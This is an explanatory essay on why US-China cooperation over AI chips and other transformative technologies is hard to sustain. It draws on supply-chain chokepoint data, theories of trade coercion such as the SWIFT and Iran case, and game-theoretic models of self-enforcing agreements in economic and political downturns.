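# Great-power cooperation on AI and other transformative technologies, and why it becomes costly in downturns

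## What makes cooperation between rival states costly, and what counts as a downturn?

Great-power cooperation on technology means formal or tacit agreements between rival states to limit, share or jointly manage a technology that could shift the balance of power between them. The best-known cases are the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, which capped the battle fleets of the leading sea powers, and the nuclear arms agreements between Washington and Moscow. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the newest candidate for such agreements. Each party has to give something up to keep an agreement of this kind, and there is reason to think the sacrifice grows when the economy shrinks or relations between the parties worsen.

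The difficulty was visible in a single week of November 2026. On Monday the 16th, the US Commerce Department filed a rule that restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American AI chips in data centres outside China. The rule took effect on the 19th, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that day. Afterwards, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed to keep a human involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to stay under human control, but does not mention a military agreement.

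Within four days, one government withheld a technology from the other and, by Bessent's account, both accepted a limit on how to use it. Bessent saw no tension, because the pledge had "nothing to do with competition". He may well be right, probably because the pledge requires less sacrifice than sharing the technology would. The governments give up little by promising to keep a human in the decision as long as neither army wants to hand the decision over, but a government that lets a rival train its best models on its chips could lose its lead.

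### Agreements that no court can enforce

Cooperation here means that each state changes what it would otherwise do on condition that the other does too. For example, two states cooperate when both want a weapon but each refrains from building it as long as the other does too. If neither state wants the weapon, not building it doesn't count as cooperation. States can cooperate without being friends or trusting each other's goodwill.

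A court can order a company to pay for breaking a contract, but no court can compel the United States or China to keep an agreement. An agreement between them therefore has to be a *self-enforcing agreement*, which lasts only while each party gains more from keeping it than from breaking it. Two governments can sign in good faith, and one may still find three years later that it would gain more by breaking the agreement. The length of time an agreement lasts is also weak evidence of cooperation, because an agreement that requires nothing of either party is easy to keep.

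Two states are *interdependent* when each would lose something if exchange between them stopped. The losses need not be equal, and seldom are. A state that buys nearly all of some metal from a rival, and sells goods that the rival could get elsewhere, is in a much weaker position than one would infer from the trade balance.

### Two kinds of downturn

An *economic downturn* is a recession, a financial crisis or a collapse of trade. The United States went through one in 2001, after its telecommunications boom ended. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, retells the episode with AI investors in mind. Capital spending by listed American telecoms companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion by 2002. WorldCom, Global Crossing and many smaller carriers failed, and the slump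 accounted for a large part of the fall in American investment in information technology. Demand for digital communication kept growing even as companies that had overbuilt failed.

Marciniak does not predict a repeat of the telecoms bust. Much of today's AI investment comes from profitable companies with large cash flows, whereas the telecoms entrants had borrowed heavily. But AI chips lose their value quickly, while optical fibre stays useful for a long time, so an AI bust might leave behind less that is still useful.

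A *political downturn* is a sharp worsening of relations between states, with or without a recession. The US-China downturn of August 2022, for example, had no economic cause. It began when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Beijing responded by suspending climate talks with Washington and cutting off several military channels.

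The two kinds of downturn can happen together, and each can cause the other, but either can also happen alone. The chip industry was booming in 2026. Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) puts the revenue of the ten largest contract chipmakers at nearly $53.5 billion for the second quarter, up 11.5 percent from the previous quarter. Washington still tightened its chip rules. A slump in chips did not cause the strain in relations that November, and anyone who blames "the downturn" for a broken agreement should say which kind they mean.

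### What a state pays

Keeping an agreement with a rival can harm a state in five ways. The claims below about downturns are expectations, which the historical record may or may not support.

The most obvious cost of cooperation is that a state that limits a technology gives up the gains it would have made from it. For AI, those gains are both commercial and military. Bessent calls the lead of American laboratories the best defence against Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks, so in his view a mutual slowdown would reduce safety as well as income. An economic downturn might raise the cost of cooperation, because a government with a weak economy needs the income more, but it might equally lower it, because racing is expensive too.

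Cooperation also exposes each state to cheating. A state that keeps an agreement falls behind if its rival secretly breaks it, and the danger grows the longer the breach takes to discover. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, and the case gives an idea of how long discovery can take. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed's sites with the Singapore police a month later. The criminal inquiry was still running in November 2026. The suspected breach was of an *export control* (a rule that requires a government licence to sell or share a technology abroad), not a treaty, and the investigators had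 help from a friendly government, which inspectors in a rival's territory could not count on. A political downturn might increase the danger, since each side then has more motive to cheat and more reason to suspect the other.

States can reduce their exposure to cheating by letting inspectors in, but inspections can reveal military secrets, so more protection against cheating usually means less secrecy. To confirm that a human approves every major strike, a foreign official would presumably need to know a good deal about how the other side's command software works, which armies are especially reluctant to reveal. Udinmwen pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the Shenzhen pledge will work. A political downturn might make the secrets more valuable, because war planners could use what inspectors learned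 when relations were calm.

Cooperation also tends to make each side rely on the other, which a partner can exploit. China put gallium, a metal that chipmakers need, under export licensing in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024. The price outside China rose sharply, as Akimitsu recounts in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of concentration in the AI supply chain. A political downturn might make this reliance riskier by making a supply cut-off more likely, and an economic one by leaving buyers with less money to build a second source.

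Finally, cooperation exposes politicians to personal blame. Many American lawmakers think the chip controls are too weak. In the week before the new rule, Bessent said publicly that the Commerce Department, under Howard Lutnick, had been late to act against Megaspeed. Trump then suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, Lutnick was blamed for protecting the relationship. Either kind of downturn might make this worse, because people who have lost their jobs look for someone abroad to blame, and restraint looks like weakness during a quarrel.

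### Who supplies what in AI

Advanced AI is called "transformative" because it is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that changes how work gets done across most of an economy, as electricity did. Marciniak describes it as an accelerated reallocation of capital, energy, natural resources, labour and political power. A navy that gives up a battleship loses only a weapon, but the chips that train a model for military planning can also train one for drug design or customer service. A limit aimed at military planning will therefore probably restrict the other uses too, so states that agree to it forgo larger gains from the start.

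No state makes everything AI requires at home. A model needs computing power, which comes from chips. Chips in turn require design software, machines to print the circuits, memory and packaging (the step that joins memory and processor into one working part). All of this depends on electricity and refined minerals. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, judge that owning every layer of this supply chain is infeasible for almost any country. They rank China among the leaders in every layer, and the United States in every layer except physical inputs such as minerals, but they consider neither country fully integrated.

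Several of the layers are *chokepoints*: goods, services or network hubs that many need, few supply, and a government can close. Akimitsu measures how narrow each one is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use to judge mergers:

HHI = 10,000 × Σ sᵢ²

Here sᵢ is each supplier's share of the market as a fraction. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American agencies call anything above 1,800 highly concentrated. Three firms make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Their shares at the end of 2025 were 57, 22 and 21 percent, which gives a score of 57² + 22² + 21² = 4,174, the same as a market of about 2.4 equal firms. The newer shares in Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* lower the score to roughly 3,900, because Samsung has been catching up. Chip fabrication, by contrast, has become more concentrated. Taiwan's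 TSMC reached a record 72.5 percent of the market for making chips to other firms' designs in the second quarter of 2026, as Focus Taiwan reported in *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

| Step | Main suppliers and shares | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-design software | Three firms, 74% together | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| AI processors | One firm (evidently Nvidia, US), about 86% | 2025 | Akimitsu |
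| Extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands), 100% | 2026 | Akimitsu |
| Contract fabrication, all chips | TSMC (Taiwan) 72.5%, Samsung (South Korea) 5.9%, SMIC (China) 5.4% | Q2 2026 | Focus Taiwan, Evertiq |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, about 90% | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (South Korea) 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron (US) 18% | Q2 2026 | Counterpoint Research |
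| Rare-earth processing | China, 90% | 2024 | Akimitsu |
| Gallium production | China, 99% | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Frontier models, by number released | China 48%, US 41% | 2025 | Akimitsu |

The fabrication row covers all chips, including the simple ones in cars and washing machines. For the most advanced logic chips, Akimitsu gives Taiwan 92 percent, but that figure comes from a 2021 source. The last row counts releases of *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, but does not show which of them is best. Usage is also a poor guide to quality. In July 2026, Chinese models with freely downloadable weights drew about 66 percent of the activity on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, but that figure covers only one platform in one month.

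Even so, the United States and its partners control the chokepoints in chip design, printing and packaging, while China controls those in refining. Each could hurt the other, and in most of these layers spending more money would not quickly repair the damage. Akimitsu reasons that a one percent rise in an input's price raises the finished product's cost by one percent times that input's share of the cost. Gallium accounts for almost none of a chip's cost, so even if its price rose tenfold, the chip would cost barely more, but having no gallium at all would stop production.

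China's dominance in cobalt and graphite has little to do with geology. It has 1.3 percent of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79 percent of the cobalt, and it has 32 percent of the graphite reserves but refines 93 percent of the graphite. Other countries could build refineries, but private firms hesitate to do so when the dominant supplier can undercut them until they close. A new mine also takes a decade or more from discovery to first output. Policy could remove this dependence in fifteen years, but that would be too late for a government facing a crisis this winter.

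### Three views of trade between rivals

People who agree on all these numbers still disagree about what they imply. One long-standing view is that trade restrains rivals, because a government is reluctant to cause a rupture that would lose it markets, suppliers and tax revenue. Each new tie gives it more to lose. On this view, a downturn is dangerous mainly because it shrinks the trade that both sides are afraid to lose.

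The opposing view is that trade gives rival states ways to coerce each other. Akimitsu traces it to the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1945 that a large state can make smaller trading partners depend on it and then use their dependence to gain political power. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended the idea in 2019 to states that control the hubs of global networks. If they are right, governments in a political downturn use the same ties for coercion that seemed to protect against conflict in good years.

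Proponents of the third position emphasize institutions such as treaties, inspection bodies, standing committees and regular summits. These institutions cannot compel a great power either, but they can make cheating easier to see and give both sides a place to complain before they retaliate. Proponents expect either kind of downturn to do the most damage where such institutions are missing or new.

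In practice, policy tends to combine more than one of these. Tanner and colleagues recommend "managed interdependence", in which a country maps its dependence layer by layer, finds additional suppliers where it can and relies on partners for the rest. After returning from Shenzhen, Bessent said that the United States did not want to decouple its economy from China's and just needed to "de-risk".

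## How does trade dependence become a means of coercion?

Two countries that trade can hurt each other by stopping. A government can interrupt trade because it controls its borders and has authority over its own firms. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), Albert Hirschman argued that this ability was the source of its influence. The government may never have to stop trade, because a partner that would struggle to find another buyer has reason to be accommodating even before anyone makes a threat.

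When trade between a large and a small country stops, the small one is hurt more. If a small country sells 60 percent of its exports to a large neighbour, and those goods make up 2 percent of the neighbour's imports, a stoppage would be an emergency for the small country but only a nuisance for the large one. Hirschman had in mind Germany's pre-war trade with the small states of central and south-eastern Europe, but he thought that friendly trade between big and small countries carried the same potential for coercion. He also devised an index of how far a country's trade depends on a few partners, which was the forerunner of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index.

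The 1945 book drew one brief summary in a political science journal, and other economists rarely if ever cited it, according to Eichengreen in *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*. Economists have now returned to it with better data. Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, found that when relations between countries worsen, governments adjust their trade to gain power over each other before a dispute arises. So in a political downturn, governments build up trade dependence as well as using what already exists. By Liu and Yang's measure, China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest, according to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025).

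### Who can adjust, and at what cost

A high import share is a poor measure of weakness. Keohane and Nye (2012) explain why in *Power and Interdependence*, first published in 1977. The less dependent side of a relationship has a bargaining advantage because it would lose less if the relationship changed. But how much a country loses depends partly on how well it can adjust, so they distinguish *sensitivity*, how much it suffers from a shock while its policies stay the same, from *vulnerability*, how much it still suffers after changing them.

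If two countries each import 35 percent of their oil, a price rise may hurt both equally at first. But if one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost and the other has none, the second is much more vulnerable. The United States imported about 85 percent of its bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium, but Keohane and Nye refuse to call it vulnerable to the exporters without knowing how much time and money it would take to obtain substitutes.

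Keohane and Nye's best example is grain. Soviet purchases between 1972 and 1975 sharply raised American grain prices, so the American economy was sensitive to them. But the United States had tolerable alternatives to selling. It could store the grain, let prices at home fall or give more away as food aid. If the Soviet Union didn't buy, it had to slaughter livestock and eat less meat. Keohane and Nye conclude that the United States could use the trade as a bargaining tool, as long as interest groups that wanted more exports did not take control of the policy.

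### Why networks grow hubs

A country that loses a trading partner can usually look for another, but a bank has no comparable alternative if it loses access to the system that nearly all banks use to send payment instructions. For this reason, Farrell and Newman's 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence* examines the structure of whole networks rather than pairs of countries.

Newcomers tend to join networks that others already use, because a network becomes more useful as more people use it, so each arrival makes the next more likely. The best-connected members also see more and learn faster, which gives others another reason to connect to them. Eventually a few hubs have most of the links. Leaving is then hard, since a rival network is of little use until many users move to it together.

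Hubs can form without government planning, because firms build them to save money or gain market power. American and other Western firms led the most recent wave of globalisation, so many hubs ended up where the United States or European governments could exert power over them. Farrell and Newman think that many lopsided networks become more so, at least in the short to medium term, whereas Keohane and Nye had expected them to even out as new links filled the gaps.

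Almost every major bank in the world depends on SWIFT, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. In the early 1970s banks sent these messages by telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, developed its own system, which it hoped to sell to other banks. European banks and First National City's American competitors feared becoming dependent on that system, so they built SWIFT, with headquarters near Brussels to avoid the rivalry between New York and London. About 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT in 1977. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

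### SWIFT and Iran

A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the *panopticon effect*, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can observe everyone else. The government can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the *chokepoint effect*.

Governments used SWIFT to monitor payments before they used it to block them. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, asked for access to SWIFT's records. SWIFT refused, arguing that it carried messages like a telephone company. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the data, and SWIFT could hardly resist because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. Some Europeans later objected on civil liberties grounds, but most of their governments quietly accepted the programme as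 long as Washington shared what it learned.

In 2012 Iran's major financial institutions, including its central bank, lost access to SWIFT and with it their normal route into international payments. Nineteen Iranian banks and about twenty-five other Iranian institutions relied on SWIFT at the time. In January an American pressure group, United Against Nuclear Iran, publicly accused SWIFT of helping to finance Iran's nuclear programme. On February 2 the Senate Banking Committee adopted language that would have let the US government punish SWIFT itself. In March the European Union, which had its own worries about the programme, banned messaging services for the targeted banks, and SWIFT then disconnected them.

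Iran wanted its banks' access to SWIFT back. Its foreign minister, Javad Zarif, said in July 2015 that the nuclear deal would depend on whether the United States was willing to lift sanctions, and the final agreement did lift the SWIFT measures. Coercion therefore probably helped produce an arms agreement. But the agreement left the means of coercion in place. When the United States withdrew in 2018, it threatened to cut the banks off again. SWIFT removed key Iranian institutions despite the EU's objections, saying that it wanted to protect the stability of the financial system. The same leverage also made it easier for the United States to leave the agreement.

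Farrell and Newman argue that a state has this kind of power only if it has legal or physical authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can use that authority. The EU had plenty of authority over SWIFT, which is based in Belgium, but it had nothing like the US Treasury's sanctions office and could act against SWIFT's users only when its member states agreed unanimously. The United States had authority over the biggest internet companies but few legal tools for ordering them to cut other countries off, and several administrations believed that an open internet served American interests. The National Security Agency did have the powers it needed for surveillance, so the US government monitored internet traffic on a huge scale but seldom tried to block it.

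The events of 2018 complicate the condition about authority. Farrell and Newman thought the United States would have struggled to act alone against united European opposition in 2012. Six years later, it threatened SWIFT over European objections and got most of what it wanted. A government may not need a hub on its own territory if the hub depends heavily on access to that government's market.

Some markets have no hub. Oil, for example, has many sellers and buyers, so no single government can shut most countries out of the market. A country that trades little is also harder to coerce, but it gives up income every year.

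### How much a threat is worth

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models how much a state that controls a hub can demand. In the model, one powerful state, the hegemon, controls something that foreign firms use, such as a payment service. First, every government sets taxes, subsidies and restrictions for its own firms. Then the hegemon makes each foreign firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer: meet a demand or lose access. The demand may be for money, a change in whom the firm trades with, or a political concession. Finally, the firms decide whether to accept, and production takes place.

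A firm that accepts gets its *inside option*, meaning what it earns with access. A firm that refuses gets its *outside option*, meaning what it can still earn without access. It accepts only if

V − T ≥ V°

where V is the value of the inside option, T is the cost of the demand and V° is the value of the outside option. Economists call this a *participation constraint*. Take a bank that earns 100 with the hegemon's payment service and 60 without it. The bank will put up with any demand that costs it 40 or less, and refuse one that costs 41. The hegemon's power over the bank is the gap, 40.

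The hegemon can widen the gap by making its own service more attractive or by making the alternatives worse. Clayton and colleagues use this to explain why a country like China might subsidise its exports. In standard trade theory, a large exporter gains by raising its prices. But cheap exports discourage other countries from making the goods themselves, which leaves those countries with poor alternatives.

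Economies of scale do much the same without any deliberate policy. Suppose only half the world's banks use the shared payment system. Our bank might earn 85 with it and 65 with a home system that many domestic banks still use, a gap of 20. As the other banks switch, the shared system improves and our bank earns 100, while the home system loses users and would now earn it only 60. The bank is 15 better off, but the gap has grown to 40, so the hegemon can demand twice as much. The bank's gain and the hegemon's power both come from banks moving to the shared system, so it is hard to have the first without the second.

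### Why the last few percent matter most

The hegemon's power also depends on how much of an input it controls, and the relationship is far from proportional. Suppose a country buys similar inputs from several foreign suppliers. Economists describe how easily it can switch between them with an *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If σ is 5, a one percent rise in one supplier's relative price makes buyers cut their relative purchases from it by about 5 percent. In the standard formula, the cost P of the whole basket of foreign inputs satisfies

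P^(1 − σ) = Σ aₖ pₖ^(1 − σ)

where pₖ is the price of supplier k's version and aₖ is a weight for how useful it is. Each supplier's share of spending equals its term in the sum divided by the total. If suppliers with a combined share s disappear, only a fraction 1 − s of the sum remains, so

new cost ÷ old cost = (1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1))

With σ at 5, the exponent is −1/4. Losing half of the basket raises its cost by 19 percent, losing 85 percent raises it by 61 percent, and losing 95 percent raises it by 111 percent. The last two losses differ by only ten percentage points, but the cost rises much more in the last case because only a third as much supply survives, 5 percent of the basket instead of 15.

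Clayton and colleagues use the same formula with an elasticity of 6 for goods and 1.78 for financial services, which are much harder to replace. The table shows how much this difference matters.

| Share of foreign supply lost | Cost multiple, σ = 5 | Goods, σ = 6 | Finance, σ = 1.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.15 | 2.4 |
| 85% | 1.61 | 1.46 | 11.4 |
| 95% | 2.11 | 1.82 | 46.6 |

These multiples apply only to the basket of foreign inputs. A country that makes most of its own supplies, or spends little on the input, loses much less overall. The full measure of power therefore includes how much a country imports, how easily domestic suppliers can fill the gap, and how much it spends on each sector.

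The difference shows in a hypothetical country that devotes 5 percent of its spending on inputs to finance and buys a fifth of that abroad. With the parameters that Clayton and colleagues use, losing 80 percent of its foreign financial services would reduce its producers' profits by about 9 percent. Losing 90 percent would reduce them by 13 percent, and losing 99 percent by 26 percent. Profits are only part of national income, so the whole economy would lose proportionally less. The calculation also assumes that firms have time to rearrange their purchases, so it is closer to measuring what Keohane and Nye call vulnerability than what they call sensitivity. The damage in the first weeks could be much worse.

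Liu and Yang measured countries' power to disrupt trade and found the United States weaker than its size would suggest. In 2019 data, almost all of China's power came from goods, while finance was an important source of American power. One reason for the American result may be that the United States and its allies together often supplied more than 80 or 90 percent of a country's imported financial services. Estimates for sectors this broad can also miss narrow chokepoints such as rare earths.

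A second supplier can help protect a country from coercion even if that supplier is small and not especially friendly. Suppose China supplied a tenth of a country's imported finance and the American-led group's share fell from 90 to 80 percent. By withdrawing, the group could then multiply the cost of the basket by about 8, instead of 19. China could raise it by only 14 percent, so most of the power the group lost would disappear rather than pass to China.

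### Self-protection and self-restraint

Governments can anticipate this threat. If the hegemon is going to take the whole gap of 40, the bank in the example ends up with 60 whether it accepts or refuses, so its government has good reason to raise the 60, even if doing so lowers the 100. It can subsidise the home payment system or restrict the foreign one. *Economic security policy* consists of measures like these, which a state takes in advance to depend less on a supplier that might coerce it.

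In the simplest version of the model, every country bans the hegemon's service outright. If all of a country's banks use the home system, they might earn 70 each, which is more than 60, but nobody earns 100 any more. Each departure also makes the shared system less useful to those who remain, which gives them more reason to leave. No government counts the harm its exit does to the others. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop", and they prove that in this version every country would have been better off with no coercion and no defences against it. The hegemon also loses its power, because nobody depends on it.

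The extreme result, a total ban, follows from assuming that the hegemon takes everything it can. The more general version predicts only a tendency to move away from what the hegemon controls. Governments could get much of the security they want by finding second suppliers for a few critical inputs and leaving the rest of their trade alone. But each may go further than that because it ignores the harm to everyone else.

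The hegemon can prevent this by limiting its own demands. Suppose it commits to taking no more than a tenth of what the bank earns with access. The bank then keeps 90, more than the 70 it would get from the home system, so its government has much less reason to leave. The hegemon collects 10 instead of nothing. Clayton and colleagues prove that, in the simple version of their model, a small enough share makes both the hegemon and the other countries better off than they would be with no commitment. They suggest that bodies such as the World Trade Organization can serve this purpose. A dominant state may therefore want rules that bind only itself, even if it has no goodwill towards the countries that benefit.

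However, the model assumes that the commitment holds. Once other countries have let their home systems shrink, the hegemon could break its word and demand 40 instead of 10. The promise therefore has to be self-enforcing, like any other agreement between states. Clayton and colleagues suggest that great powers' commitment to the old rules may have weakened. They write that China under Xi and the United States under Trump have used economic threats on a much larger scale than earlier governments did, and that many countries are reconsidering their dependence as a result.

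The model also has only one hegemon, whereas the United States and China can each cut the other off from something, and either can retaliate. The theory is therefore a better guide to the position of the countries between them, such as those that lost access to American AI models in June 2026, than to a bargain between the two.

### Why threats fail

Some targets adapt to escape the pressure. Farrell and Newman report that China's government began seriously reconsidering its reliance on foreign chips after Washington cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. When Western governments threatened to expel Russia from SWIFT over Ukraine, President Putin said that other countries were already setting up alternative payment systems. Farrell and Newman expected such efforts to wear down American power only slowly unless allies joined in. European states' defection would matter most because they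 control some of the hubs and could more credibly build new ones.

Firms also adapt, legally or illegally. Many Western managers already want at least one supplier outside China. Other firms may buy through a front company or a middleman in a third country, as American officials suspect happened with Nvidia chips and Megaspeed. Evasion improves a firm's outside option. If the bank in the example could get 90 through an intermediary, the hegemon's power over it would fall from 40 to 10, even if the hegemon's official market share stayed the same.

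A state may also refuse a demand even when refusing hurts it more than complying would. Keohane and Nye point out that the weaker side often cares more about the outcome and is more willing to suffer for it, as North Vietnam was. A cornered state may turn to force. The United States exploited Japan's dependence on imports with an embargo in 1940 and 1941, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and the Philippines. The participation constraint fits these cases only if T includes humiliation and fear of further demands as well as money. Both are hard to measure, and they probably grow in a political downturn, because that is when giving in to a rival looks most like surrender.

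Gurney, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence*, build this reaction into a simulation in which the target's government passes foreign pressure along until it discovers who is behind it, then turns against it. They assume this switch, so the simulation is not evidence that real governments behave this way. But they do cite political scientist Leonard Schoppa's study of American pressure on Japanese trade policy, in which direct demands worked less well than demands that strengthened reformers inside Japan.

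How often threats fail depends partly on the standard for success. David Baldwin, another political scientist, argues that governments almost never win full compliance, whatever instrument they use, so sanctions should be judged against the government's other options. Even so, governments impose sanctions more often than their record seems to justify. Gurney and colleagues summarise Daniel Drezner's explanation that hostile states have incentives to sanction each other even when sanctions are unlikely to work. If he is right, a political downturn will bring more attempts at coercion, even when both governments have good reason to expect them to fail.

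## Why is an agreement harder to keep in bad times?

A government that has promised a rival to hold back a technology can break that promise in any year. It then has a head start until the rival finds out and responds, but it loses the agreement's benefits in later years. The agreement is self-enforcing if that later loss is larger than the early gain.

Game theorists usually model such agreements as a repeated *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a game in which each player does better in any single round by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Because the game repeats, each player can threaten to stop cooperating if the other cheats. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of two rivals that may leave each other's spy satellites alone because each expects to lose its own if it shoots one down.

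### The condition for keeping an agreement

Suppose that one violation ends cooperation for good, which is the harshest punishment. A state then keeps the agreement if

G ≤ vδ/(1 − δ)

Here G is the one-time gain from cheating, and v is how much better off the state is in each year of cooperation than in a year without the agreement. The *discount factor* δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the state gives to next year's gains compared with this year's. If δ is 0.8, a gain of 1 is worth 0.8 if it comes in one year and 0.64 if it comes in two. The right side is the sum of the future gains from cooperation, vδ + vδ² + vδ³ + …, which equals vδ/(1 − δ).

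If G = 10, v = 3 and δ = 0.8, future cooperation is worth 3 × 0.8/0.2 = 12. This is more than G, so the agreement holds. If a crisis lowers δ to 0.7, future cooperation is worth only 7. If the crisis leaves δ at 0.8 but lowers v to 2, future cooperation is worth 8. Both values are less than G, so cheating is the better option in either case.

Much smaller changes would be enough to break the agreement, which fails once δ drops below about 0.77 or v drops below 2.5. It is especially sensitive to δ, because a one percent fall in δ from 0.8 cuts the value of the future by about five percent, while a one percent fall in v cuts it by only one percent.

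δ can fall without anyone becoming more impatient, because the weight a government gives to next year also depends on whether it thinks the agreement will still exist. Say a government would value a certain gain next year at 0.9 and sees an 89 percent chance that the agreement will survive until then. Its δ is 0.9 × 0.89, or about 0.8. If a quarrel lowers that chance to 78 percent, δ is about 0.7, and the government has reason to cheat now because it expects the agreement to collapse anyway. So a political downturn can end an agreement just by making people expect it to end. An economic downturn probably works more through impatience, for example when a finance minister has to close a budget gap before the next election.

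### Surges and slumps

Economists have studied the effect of good and bad times on agreements most closely in the case of tariffs. *A Theory of Managed Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 1988; journal version 1990) is the starting point for this research. It models two countries that trade a single good. Each country's output varies randomly from period to period, and this determines how much the two would trade without tariffs. Both governments see that amount before they choose their tariffs. A tariff benefits the country that imposes it, because foreign sellers lower their price to keep their customers and so pay part of the tax. When both governments impose tariffs, both countries lose.

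The more the countries trade, the more money a government can extract from foreigners by cheating. In this model, the gain from breaking a free-trade agreement grows with the square of the trade volume. If the usual volume gives a G of 10, a volume 20 percent higher gives 10 × 1.2² = 14.4. The volume varies randomly and independently from one period to the next, so a surge this year doesn't change the volume expected next year. The value of the future therefore stays at 12, and the government now gains more by cheating than by keeping the agreement.

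The agreement can survive this if the governments let each other raise tariffs a little, which reduces trade and so reduces the temptation to break the agreement. In the example, the tariff they need is only about 9 percent of the one each would set in a trade war. Bagwell and Staiger see the same logic in the safeguard clauses of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization. These clauses let a country raise trade barriers after unforeseen developments, which may keep it from abandoning the agreement. Bown and Crowley (2009), in *Self-Enforcing Trade Agreements*, found that American import policy between 1997 and 2006 was consistent with the theory.

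Many earlier studies reported that trade barriers rise in recessions, although the argument above seems to suggest that agreements are in most danger in good times, when trade is high. *Protection and the Business Cycle* (Bagwell and Staiger, 1995) offers an explanation. In a boom, trade is growing fast, so governments expect to have more to lose next year than this year if the agreement fails. In a recession, trade grows slowly, so they expect to gain less from keeping the agreement. The journal version (Bagwell and Staiger, 2003) has the same result.

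In the example above, if v starts at 3 and grows by 3 percent a year, future cooperation is worth about 14 instead of 12. If v shrinks by 4 percent a year, it is worth just under 10, and the agreement fails even though today's trade is the same.

The two results are compatible because today's *level* of trade determines G, while its expected *growth* determines the value of the future. An isolated surge in imports raises only G, so it leads to more protection. A rise that belongs to a boom raises both, and Bagwell and Staiger find that it can support freer trade. If G and v fell by the same proportion, the condition would not change. On this reasoning, the most dangerous moment is the start of a downturn, when trade is still high but governments already expect it to fall.

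Growth has much effect only if a government cares about the future. In their earlier paper, Bagwell and Staiger acknowledged that if a surge led governments to expect more trade later, they would also have more to lose by cheating. They thought this would reverse their result only if governments were patient enough, which they doubted. In the example, growth of 3 percent raises the value of the future by 17 percent when δ is 0.8, but by only 6 percent when δ is 0.5.

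A breakthrough that makes a secret AI programme more valuable raises G, just as a trade surge does, and it could do so while the economy is booming and the two governments are on good terms.

### Lost trade and usable force

The political scientist Dale Copeland argued in *Economic Interdependence and War* (1996) that dependence on trade keeps a state peaceful only while it expects the trade to continue. A state that has stopped making something at home gains from buying it abroad. But if its supplier cuts it off, it may end up worse off than if it had never traded. Suppose it gains 3 units a year from trade and would lose 5 a year after a cut-off. If it thinks trade is 90 percent likely to continue, it expects a gain of 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 5 = 2.2. If it thinks the chance is 50 percent, it expects a loss of 1, even though it is trading as much as before.

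Copeland applied this to Germany before each of the world wars. He was explaining why states fight, not why they break agreements, but if an agreement's main reward is continued trade, pessimism about future trade should lower v in the same way. A new export control can therefore weaken an agreement on an unrelated subject before it harms the target.

A political downturn can also change how much a state minds its rival's gains. Scholars used to disagree about whether states mainly want to do well or to do better than others. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traces the difference to the constraints states face, not to what they want. If war is too destructive to be an option, a state has no reason to refuse an agreement that gives it 3 a year and its rival 5. But if force is usable, the rival may turn its extra 2 into military strength. If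 the state expects to lose 4 a year as a result, the same agreement has a v of −1 and isn't worth keeping, however patient the state is.

Joseph Grieco called Powell's model constructive but objected that states have reasons to worry about relative gains beyond those in the model (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993). If he is right, even states that see no prospect of war may reject an agreement that favours a rival.

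Patience can do harm when power is shifting. Tingley, a political scientist who studies bargaining, notes that a rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. The more a state that expects to be dominated later cares about the future, the more reason it has to choose a costly conflict now. Suppose an agreement will bring a declining state 3 next year and −1 in every year after that. If its δ is 0.5, the agreement is worth 1 to it. If its δ is 0.8, the agreement is worth −0.8. A government that expects its rival to take the lead in AI for good might reason this way, and reminding it of the long term would make it less willing to keep an agreement.

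### When each side suspects the other

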